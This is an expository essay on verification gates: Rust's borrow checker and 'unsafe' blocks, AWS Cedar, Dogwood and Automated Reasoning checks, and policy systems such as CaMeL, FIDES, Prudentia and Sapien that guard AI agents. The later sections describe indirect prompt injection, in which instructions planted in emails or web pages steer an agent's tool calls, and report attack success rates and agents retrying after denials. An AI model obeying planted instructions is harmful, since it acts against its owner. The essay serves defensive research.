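Clinicians in Philadelphia could get past the block by entering an accepted reason. Rust programmers can also bypass some of their compiler's rules, by typing the word "unsafe", and in their case the arrangement has worked well. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and Rust's does this only if it can establish that the program uses memory correctly. Rust's main rivals, C and C++, leave that to the programmer, so anyone tired of having correct programs rejected has always been able to use one of them instead.

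Many programmers have moved to Rust anyway. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) quotes a report that Meta's engineers wrote twice as much Rust in the first part of 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. AI coding agents account for some of that growth, so it is an imperfect measure of what people prefer. Matsakis, who helped design Rust, thinks people come to it for its speed and stay for its reliability. The compiler does most of its checking before the program runs, so its strictness places little burden on users of the finished program.

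### A safe transfer that the compiler rejects

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner is no longer in use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value may have either any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it.

The rule prevents a common and dangerous mistake. Suppose one reference points to the first item in a list while another part of the program adds items. If the list outgrows its space, the program moves it and frees the old memory. The reference now points to memory that may hold something else, which attackers can exploit. The part of the compiler that enforces the rule, the borrow checker, also rejects this harmless program:

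```rust
let mut accounts = [500, 300];
let from = &mut accounts[0];
let to = &mut accounts[1];
*from -= 100;
*to += 100;
```

The first line creates two account balances. The next two lines each take a mutable reference to one balance, and the last two transfer 100 from the first account to the second. The references point to different balances and the list never moves in memory, so the code is memory-safe.

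The compiler rejects the program because the borrow checker ignores the positions in square brackets. It treats both balances as "some element of accounts" and concludes that two references could change the same value. The Linux verifier made a similar approximation when it did not track how one number depended on another. Programs often calculate these positions while they run, and the borrow checker applies one simple rule to all positions, even constants such as 0 and 1 that are easy to tell apart.

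The programmer can fix this in seconds by writing `accounts[0] -= 100` and `accounts[1] += 100` as separate steps, so that the first borrowing ends before the second begins. A program that needs both references at once can call `split_at_mut`, a standard function that divides a list into two parts and lends them out separately. The compiler can't confirm that the two parts never overlap, so the function's developers confirmed this themselves, on behalf of every program that calls it, and marked that step as unsafe.

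### What the word "unsafe" permits

Inside a block marked "unsafe", a programmer can do a few things that the compiler otherwise forbids. The main one, as Red Hat Research Quarterly explains, is to read from a raw pointer, a memory address that might not be valid. The programmer is responsible for making sure it is. The compiler's other checks still apply, so putting the transfer program in an unsafe block would not make it compile.

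Some programs need `unsafe` blocks. In *Rust in Android*, a report on Google's phone operating system, Vander Stoep (2025) says that banning them is unworkable because an operating system has to control hardware and call code in other languages. A project that doesn't need them can set the compiler to reject them.

The marker also shows reviewers where to look. *Ruby*, by Cheng, Park and colleagues, notes that memory bugs are typically confined to the marked regions and that bug-finding tools concentrate there. However, the marker appears only in the source code, so a customer who receives the compiled program can't see where the exceptions are.

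How common the exceptions are depends on whether one counts packages or the code itself. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) searched the main public collection of Rust packages in January 2023 and found unsafe code in 21,506 of 103,516, or about 21%. In Android, about 4% of Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. These figures are compatible because a package counts as using unsafe code even if only one line in 10,000 is unsafe. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020) points out that unsafe code in any of a library's dependencies compromises the compiler's guarantee for the whole library.

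### Faster reviews and fewer faults at Google

Android offers the best evidence on whether a strict gate slows its users down. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), as Google wrote more of its new code in Rust. Vander Stoep compared the Rust changes that Android developers made with their C++ changes:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
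|---|---|
| Revisions before acceptance, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later rolled back | About a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against about 1,000 in historical C and C++ code |

The first three rows suggest that the compiler's strictness saves more work than it creates, at least once code reaches review. They exclude the time programmers spent getting their code to compile, which false rejections would increase.

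To make the comparison fairer, Google grouped changes by size and counted only its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and the report doesn't adjust for the age of the project. If developers mostly use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for repairs to old, tangled ones, the repairs would take longer to review and break more things whatever the language. More careful engineers may also have chosen Rust first, but that explanation has become less convincing because the rollback rate kept falling even as Rust overtook C++ in new code.

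The vulnerability figure for Rust is based on one fault in about 5 million lines. Chance can't explain the gap, since one fault is compatible with a rate of at most about 1.1 per million lines (at 95% confidence), which is still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison is less certain because people have searched the C and C++ code for many years, while the Rust code is newer and more of its faults may still be undiscovered. On the other hand, new code usually has more vulnerabilities than old code, which should raise Rust's rate.

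Kobzol (2026) explains in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that reporting habits also differ. Rust developers treat a library as faulty if safe code could misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no real program does so. C developers usually treat such misuse as the caller's mistake. A simple count of reports therefore tends to make Rust look worse than it is. The true ratio may be well below Google's "more than 1000x", but only an enormous bias could account for the whole difference.

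Unsafe blocks make up 4% of Android's 5 million lines of Rust. If that code had as many vulnerabilities per line as historical C and C++ code, Android's Rust would contain about 200, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons for the difference, including the checks that still apply inside the blocks and the extra attention reviewers give them.

### Faults in and around the marked blocks

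The one fault was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-reading library. The code could have written past the end of a buffer, but Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting the fault, because it places guard areas around large blocks of memory, and writing into a guard area crashes the program.

Other searches have found many more faults. *RUDRA*, by Bae, Kim and colleagues, describes a tool that scans Rust packages for common mistakes in unsafe code. The tool doubled the number of known memory-safety bugs in Rust in six and a half hours, according to Georgia Tech's *New Bugs Identified in Popular Programming Language*. Five years later, Bae used an AI scanner at Microsoft to examine Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several faults,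 some of which let a program with no unsafe code of its own corrupt memory. The faulty code relied on other code not failing midway, on users supplying correct functions, or on the underlying operating system.

Reading only the blocks marked unsafe would miss some of these mistakes. *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust* sorted 70 memory bugs by where the error began and where it did damage. Only 23 began and did their damage in unsafe code. In 31, a mistake in safe code caused damage in unsafe code, and in 15, a mistake in unsafe code caused damage in safe code. For example, safe code might calculate the wrong length for a buffer, and an unsafe block that may look reasonable on its own might then use that length without checking it.

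Many unsafe functions also have conditions that the compiler doesn't check, so programmers have to read the documentation and follow it. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* classified a set of published vulnerabilities and traced 87% of them to misuse of such functions from the standard library.

The borrow checker has bugs too. A report filed in October 2026 showed that an 11-year-old flaw lets it accept some programs that read freed memory. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, reports the Rust project's view that exploiting the flaw takes deliberately malicious code. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) described four ways of using language models to find bugs that ordinary tools miss. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that the team asked the company's model Claude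 to prove that safe Rust is safe, and it found dozens of counterexamples, one only five lines long. The same work found more than 100 flaws in the Linux verifier.

Such flaws, like the bugs in eBPF's proof checker, matter much more when a gate has to contain an untrusted AI agent than when it only guards against honest mistakes.

Some critics conclude that a language with an escape hatch shouldn't be called safe. Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, describes their preferred alternative, Fil-C, which compiles existing C and C++ programs and halts them if they attempt an invalid memory access. Like Rex, it makes fewer false rejections at the risk of stopping a program partway, and it has to track memory while the program runs. Google's choice of Rust makes sense where speed matters and a crash would be damaging, while Fil-C seems better suited to old programs that nobody wants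 to rewrite.

### Which of these advantages an AI agent would have

A coding agent has nearly all of them, because its rejected actions are programs that it can rewrite. Google used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C image library, in Rust. The new version ran as fast as the old one, but the work still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

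Agents that pay bills or treat patients have to follow a different kind of rule from those Rust's compiler checks. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Memory safety is universal, so Rust's designers could formalize it once for millions of programs. But each company has its own budget, suppliers and privacy promises, so somebody has to formalize these for that company. Rust's compiler doesn't check such program-specific rules, so it would accept code for a transfer that took 100 from one account and added 1,000 to the other.

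Exceptions may also be more common for AI actions than in Rust, and reviewing each one is less useful. A few experts checked `split_at_mut`, and programs have relied on it ever since. But a manager who approves a payment to an unlisted plumber approves only that payment. Adding the plumber to the approved list is more useful, since later payments can then pass without review. However, many exceptions depend on circumstances that won't recur, and a general rule based on one of them could be dangerous.

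It also matters who grants the exception. A Rust programmer can write "unsafe" without asking anyone, which is tolerable because colleagues usually review the code before release. An agent that could mark its own actions as exceptions would face no check at all. A marked action therefore has to wait until someone else allows it, which can take a long time, as it did for the drug orders in Philadelphia.

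Even a justified exception can undermine proofs elsewhere, much as a fault in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses. Suppose the company in the earlier example has committed €7,400 of its €10,000 budget, and a manager approves an urgent €2,000 payment outside the ledger. The agent then proves that the €1,850 printing invoice fits, because it would bring the ledger to €9,250. The proof is valid, but the real total would be €11,250. The company can prevent this by recording exceptional payments in the ledger too, but it's harder to record every effect of an email sent under an exception.

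The comparison is weakest on rewriting. Some actions have acceptable substitutes. An agent can book a refundable room instead of a non-refundable one, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or save a message as a draft instead of sending it. These substitutes are often safer as well as easier to justify, so a gate that pushes agents towards them does some good. But other actions have no equivalent, such as giving warfarin and TMP-SMX to a patient who needs both.

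A rejected program also does nothing while its author rewrites it, and an accepted one can usually be withdrawn. Google could roll back changes and measure how often it did so, and it fixed its one dangerous overflow before any customer received it. But an agent's payment may take effect as soon as the gate accepts it. The company could hold each payment for an hour to give people time to catch mistakes and inspect exceptions. That delay would be fine for a printing invoice, but not for a plumber who wants a deposit before coming out to a burst pipe.

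## Amazon's decidable policy language and logic checks

Rust's compiler enforces rules that suit every program, but refund limits and spending caps differ from one company to the next. Companies can write such rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Cedar is an authorization language, so its rules determine who may do what in a computer system. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that any customer could apply Cedar rules to the tool calls of AI agents.

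Cedar's questions are all decidable, so the gate can judge each tool call itself and the agent doesn't have to supply a proof.

### What Cedar leaves out

The more a language can express, the harder it is for software to answer general questions about rules written in it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language's designers balanced expressiveness against ease of analysis. Cedar has no general loops, and its rules can't change data. AWS's *Limitations* adds that it has no floating-point numbers, which most programming languages use for fractions, and no regular expressions, the usual notation for describing patterns in text.

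A richer language could usually decide a single request too. Cedar's restrictions matter because they let a solver answer questions about every possible request at once. To compare an old set of rules with a new one, for example, the solver looks for a request r with

old(r) ≠ new(r).

If the two policy sets decide any request differently, the policy author sees such a request. Otherwise, the sets are equivalent. If Cedar allowed unrestricted loops, Rice's theorem would rule out any procedure that could always determine whether two sets are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar's translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, and their examples took 75 milliseconds on average to translate and solve.

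This analysis can find false rejections before they affect customers. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop with two rules. One permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. A prohibition always overrides a permission in Cedar, so no gold customer can get a refund. The analysis reports the conflict when someone tries to install the rules.

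### A refund that the gate must refuse

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to €200 within 30 days of delivery:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 }
unless { context.input.daysSinceDelivery > 30 };
```

Here "principal" is whoever makes the request and "resource" is what the request acts on. The rule doesn't restrict either. `context.input` holds the values the agent passes to the refund tool. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

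A customer wants €60 back for a lamp that arrived cracked 45 days ago. She spent six weeks in hospital and opened the box when she got home. A shop assistant would refund her, but the gate denies the request because the limit is 30 days.

The shop would like to add "unless the customer has a good reason for the delay", but Cedar can't express "good reason". According to AWS, a rule can read the tool's inputs and the caller's identity tags, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also lists the current time. The shop could create a yes-or-no input called `goodReason`, but the agent would fill it in itself. The tool can check a delivery date against the shop's records, but it has no records for checking an excuse. The identity tags are more trustworthy because the language model can't alter them. The shop could therefore write a second rule that lets anyone tagged as a supervisor issue late refunds,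 so a person would have to handle the lamp refund.

AWS's gateway also removes from the agent's list any tool that the rules would always deny. This prevents pointless attempts, but it makes false rejections harder to count, because the agent never proposes an action that needs a tool missing from its list.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Plain Cedar evaluates one request at a time. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem, using the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The agent learns the recipient and the amount only by reading the transaction history. A rule that can't refer to that history must either let the agent pay anyone or block the refund.

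AWS addresses this problem with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can permit a refund if a supervisor approved it within the last half hour. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on such rules, so nothing would automatically catch a conflict like the one that blocked gold customers. Tiffany and colleagues accept a similar loss in their own policy language, which tests actual values while the agent runs and allows tests that software couldn't analyse in advance.

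Rules about the past can also cause new false rejections. InfoQ describes an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts requests in its example of a $50,000 cap over twelve hours, and calls this the safer reading. But failed requests then count too. If a $30,000 transfer fails because the receiving system is down, a retry brings the total to $60,000, and the gate blocks it although no money has moved.

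Under AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so a supervisor's approval on Friday can't authorize a refund on Monday. Dogwood also has no calendar, so a bank can't use it to ban wire transfers on public holidays. AWS gives "exercise sound professional judgment" as an example of a requirement that isn't a rule about any action, and suggests rewriting such requirements, enforcing them by other means or leaving them to people. Since the gate denies by default, it rejects good actions when nobody can write the rule that would permit them. Prohibitions that nobody can write let bad actions through instead.

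In a test from outside Amazon, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*) used AI to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar and applied the result to recorded runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, depending on the setup. These figures aren't a false rejection rate, because the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and ask for confirmation before writing, and an agent in a recording can't go back and do so. Mondl and colleagues also warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

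### How an answer becomes a formula

Besides Cedar, which controls what an agent does, AWS offers Automated Reasoning checks, which test an AI's statements against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An, Bayless and colleagues updated the paper under the same title.

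Their main example is a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of admission, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't. The system checks this answer in four steps:

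1. **Formalize the document.** A language model turns each passage of the policy into variables, such as `isLowSeason`, and rules that connect them. Software merges variables with the same meaning. People can then inspect, test and correct the resulting policy model, M.
2. **Translate the answer.** Three language models separately turn the question and answer into premises P (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion C (the visitor can't enter). They may use only the variables in M.
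3. **Compare the translations.** A solver checks how many of the three translations imply that C follows from P. By default, all three must.
4. **Solve.** The solver tests whether

   M ∧ P ⊨ C,

   meaning that C is true in every case that the rules and premises allow. If so, the answer is "Valid". If C is false in every case, the answer is "Invalid", and if it is true in some and false in others, the answer is "Satisfiable".

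The chatbot's answer is only Satisfiable. Without credits the visit costs $35.75, but buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers the cost to $35.34, so the senior can get in. Two Claude models from 2025 mistakenly called the answer correct when they judged it without a solver.

The logic used here is broader than Cedar's. It allows rules that multiply unknown whole numbers, which makes it undecidable in general, although a solver can easily handle fees like these.

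### What 99% soundness leaves out

An and colleagues tested the checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each. In 1,131 of the 1,689 decisions the answer was correct, and the system confirmed it in only 169 of them. The false rejection rate was therefore

962 / 1,131 ≈ 85%.

In the earlier version of the test, Bayless and colleagues had found almost the same rate, 884 out of 1,047, or 84%.

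An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4% as their main result. Soundness usually means that a system never approves a wrong answer, but they measure wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, including those where the system confirmed nothing. The system made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions (1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%). Of the 179 answers it confirmed, about one in 18 was wrong.

An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention and also report recall, the share of correct answers confirmed. The first row below is hypothetical, and the others come from their test.

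| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong answers confirmed (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several AI answers for consistency | 976 (86.3%) | 118 | 93.0% |

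With only one translation, the logical method did no better than a panel of language models giving their opinions. It made clearly fewer wrong approvals only when at least two of three translations had to agree. That requirement cut wrong approvals to 14, but it also cut confirmed correct answers from 317 to 191. Unlike the panel's opinions, the logical method gives reasons that an auditor can check.

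AWS's advertising is harder to defend. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure. In the paper, 42.4% of all verdicts were right, which is what accuracy ordinarily means.

Amazon's own researchers made all of these measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them because the extended dataset isn't public. The researchers also produced most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, so the mistakes may not resemble those of real chatbots. The 85% might have been somewhat lower if someone had corrected the policy models by hand.

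### Where the correct answers get lost

A single translation confirmed 317 correct answers, a net 148 more than when all three translations had to agree. The agreement requirement therefore accounts for about 15% of the 962 false rejections. The logic was adequate for these answers, since one translation was enough to confirm them, but they were rejected because the models translated the same sentence differently.

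In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, errors in formalizing the document kept the system from confirming many correct answers. With an uncorrected policy model, it confirmed 11 of 44 correct answers. After people spent several hours correcting the model, it confirmed 20, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The logic was the same both times, so poor formalization had caused the system to miss the nine additional answers. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the team used some of the test cases while making corrections.

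One error involved an exception. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, and later exempts those the airline refused to let board. The language model turned both passages into unconditional rules, so the solver found a contradiction and couldn't confirm a correct answer about denied boarding. As in McCarthy's rowboat problem, a later fact can't override an earlier conclusion in ordinary logic. The first rule has to include the exception, which the logic can easily express.

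Even a perfect translation wouldn't resolve ambiguities in the original document. Under the same policy, passengers may be able to get a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether those who flew anyway qualify, and only the airline can decide.

The effect of the language's own limits is harder to measure because An and colleagues don't sort the remaining rejections by cause. Their logic has no general way to express "every" or "some", so it can't state that every passenger on a booking of any size needs a ticket. They left this out because policy documents rarely need complicated statements of that kind. Missing vocabulary may matter more. If the policy model has no variable for wheelchairs, an answer about them can't be translated, even though the logic would allow such a variable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a study of translating ordinary language into logic, found that missing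 vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalizing driving law. Adding a variable for wheelchairs takes a minute, but even with a variable for "reasonable excuse", a person would still have to decide when it is true.

Agreement between translations also doesn't guarantee that they are right, because the models may share a misunderstanding. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) instead translated rules from Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checked whether each rule's two formal versions were equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. This test helps locate errors, but it would miss a mistake that survives the whole round trip.

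### What happens to an unconfirmed answer

An and colleagues argue that low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures". A company can send an unconfirmed answer back to the chatbot for revision or pass it to an employee. On the mix of answers in their benchmark, 89% would need one or the other.

Revision can reduce that number considerably. On hand-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of confirmed answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from adding missing conditions. For example, the chatbot could tell the senior that $35.40 is enough only with credits. But the system itself judged which answers were confirmed, and on the main benchmark ten rounds raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds, so a customer could wait up to a minute for an answer that needs three revisions.

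Amazon is also the source of the evidence from customers. An and colleagues name users in education, finance and logistics, and AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* describes customers in six industries. Their adoption suggests that some companies can tolerate the deferrals, but it doesn't show how many correct answers those companies lose.

Correcting the policy model by hand improves both soundness and recall, but longer documents take more work. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and people would have to review them along with the ways they interact. An airline can reuse the corrected model each time it answers the same refund questions, but the work is much harder to justify for an agent whose requests rarely repeat.

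## AI agents that must obey written policies

An office agent reads emails, web pages and shared files, all of which strangers can write to. If an email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it instead of its owner's request. This problem is called indirect prompt injection. Training makes it rarer but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen, so several research groups have put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate checks every tool call against explicit rules and, like Cedar, decides itself whether to allow the call.

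Researchers have measured how much work agents finish with and without such gates. Most used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 70 tools and 97 office and personal tasks, such as answering emails, booking hotels and paying bills.

### What the rules can refer to

The simplest rules concern the tool and its arguments. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built, can allow an agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then compares A(P′), the set of calls that the new policy allows, with A(P), the set that the old one allowed. If

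A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email. The first policy lets it find that email and nothing else. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, so the agent needs approval to use Slack. Once it has looked up the right recipient, Progent can limit messages to that person without asking anyone.

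FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, adds history and data sources. One of its rules reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks an action that would send sensitive information outside the company if untrusted content has influenced the action. Both properties spread from step to step, so a summary of a sensitive file also counts as sensitive. The rule allows outgoing emails that have only one of the two properties, which avoids blocking many good emails. Palumbo and colleagues report that on the AgentDojo benchmark, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control, which labels all data by trust and secrecy, and let agents finish substantially more work.

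The gate can still reject harmless actions if it treats everything the agent has read as a possible influence on everything the agent does next. For example, an agent that has read a supplier's brochure and then the payroll file can't email the supplier "See you on Tuesday". As with the Linux verifier's ranges, the gate no longer has the information needed to show that the action is safe.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

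CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, goes further and prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program.
2. A second model reads the emails and web pages and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
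3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

Suppose the owner asks CaMeL to pay the printing firm's latest invoice. The program finds the email, gets the amount from the second model and pays. The planner never receives the email, so an instruction in it to make another payment can't add a step. The email can affect which steps run only by selecting between branches the planner has already written, such as paying if the amount is below €2,000 and stopping otherwise. It could still supply a wrong account number, so the company also needs a policy that account numbers must come from its supplier list.

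The drawback is that the planner has to plan every step in advance. If the email says that the invoice is on the firm's website, an ordinary agent opens the website, but CaMeL's program can't unless the planner included that step. The invoice then goes unpaid even though the gate rejected nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks happened this way.

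*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that the 2025 papers on CaMeL and FIDES, a related Microsoft design, reported that enforcement cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their version of the benchmark, in which a coordinating agent delegates the same tasks to specialist agents. Completion fell from 78.4% to 38.1% with GPT-4.1 and from 86.6% to 73.2% with the newer GPT-5.5. They had switched on no security policies, so these losses came from CaMeL's separation alone, and adding policies could increase them.

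CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models. A stricter version that tracks untrusted data passed between agents cut the share to zero but lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate to 66.0%.

GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in the benchmark without any of these protections, so with them its users would have lost about 15% of their finished tasks for no visible gain. The benchmark probably makes the model look safer than it is, since attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. But a customer comparing two products notices the unfinished tasks first, the same imbalance as in the hospital trial.

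### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to gated agents. Many commercial agents ask a person for approval before any consequential action. In a benchmark, the ordinary agent runs as though a person had approved every action, while the gated agent gets no approvals. They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task, for different values of k.

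With GPT-5, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 72.3% of AgentDojo's tasks when approvals were unlimited, but only 35.1% when it could get none. FIDES, which asks only when an action doesn't comply with its policy, completed 57.1% with no approvals. That is 22 percentage points more than an agent that needs permission and doesn't get it, but 15 points less than one that never asks.

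The same researchers then built Prudentia, which gives the agent the rules and shows which data it can trust, so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, matching the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals. When approvals were allowed, it completed 80.0% and needed about 7 across all completed tasks, compared with 52 for the ordinary agent.

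The researchers assumed that a person would approve any action in a run that ended successfully, rather than testing with real users. With GPT-4o, the extra planning made a task cost about 4 to 10 times as much as with a basic labelling gate. This was still only 4 to 6 cents per task, and the researchers had not tried to reduce it.

A gate can even help agents finish more tasks when hostile text is common. On WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated websites, o4-mini completed 36.1% of the Reddit tasks as an ordinary agent and 63.9% with Prudentia, which hid the distracting text from the planner. Those tasks were simple, though, because the agent only had to upvote or comment on a post and never needed to read anything untrusted to decide what to do.

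### Sapien writes a policy for each task

Sapien, the Google system from the earlier refund example, writes a new policy for every request before the agent reads any outside content. The policy describes the sequences of calls the agent may make. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices and may then pay Acme an amount that appears on it.

If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Sapien can therefore handle tasks that CaMeL's fixed programs can't. But anyone who can edit the list can also give the agent work, which Tiffany and colleagues accept because the user chose to have the agent follow the list.

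In tests with four recent models, Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than the same model without a policy. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 much longer tasks with over 600 tools. On 20 of those tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

Many failures came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer had not seen. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

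To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% of those in Toolathlon. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the content of a file or message, which can't be assessed with fixed rules. Moon and Varshney acknowledged the same limit for honest advice.

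A plain list of permitted tools was less secure than Sapien, ruling out only 22% to 35% of the attacks on the 20 Toolathlon tasks, and agents completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with it. A list has to allow email for every purpose or for none, so its writer often left email out, whereas Sapien could allow email to one named recipient. A more expressive policy language can therefore reduce both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions, if the rules are accurate.

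### Trying again after a denial

When Sapien denies a call, it reports which condition failed, and the agent can try something else. On the full Toolathlon benchmark with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien denied 233 calls, and the agent got past 84% of the denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien denied 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent followed only 17 of them with an allowed call. Most of those denials blocked the change the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, so the agent had no alternative and either repeated the call or gave up.

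Tiffany and colleagues don't report a false rejection rate, but nobody was attacking the agents in these runs, so many of the 54 denied calls were probably legitimate. The denials occurred in 20 runs, or about 5%, and 11 of those runs failed. These counts may understate the problem, because the agent sees the policy in advance and may abandon a task without attempting a forbidden call. The plain list of tools blocked only one call in all the AgentDojo runs, but it still made some models fail up to two more tasks.

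Retries also give a fallible judge more chances to make a mistake. Sapien uses a language model for questions such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If such a judge wrongly passed 5% of bad emails, independently each time, the chance that at least one of five bad emails would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Limiting retries would reduce this risk but also stop some good actions that need several attempts.

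*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that a blocked agent state what is missing, then either ask for it, run one check or hand the task to a person. In 144 scenarios, the paper's gate blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75% to 92% of authorised cases. The second range suggests a false rejection rate of roughly 8% to 25%, far higher than Sapien's denials imply, though the scenarios were designed to test when an agent should pause.

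Critics also object to using task completion as the only measure. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks on many benchmarks, while one that stops to ask may get none. Some of the losses that researchers attribute to gates may therefore be cases where the agent was right to stop.

### The results side by side

| System and model | Benchmark | Completed without enforcement | Completed with enforcement | Interventions |
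|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | MultiAgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% | No approvals |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | MultiAgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | No approvals |
| FIDES, GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% | 57.1% alone, 78.9% with approvals | About 41 approvals |
| Prudentia, GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% | 72.7% alone, 80.0% with approvals | About 7 approvals |
| Sapien, four models | AgentDojo | Baseline | 1 to 5 fewer tasks of 97 | 54 denials in 388 runs, returned to the agent |
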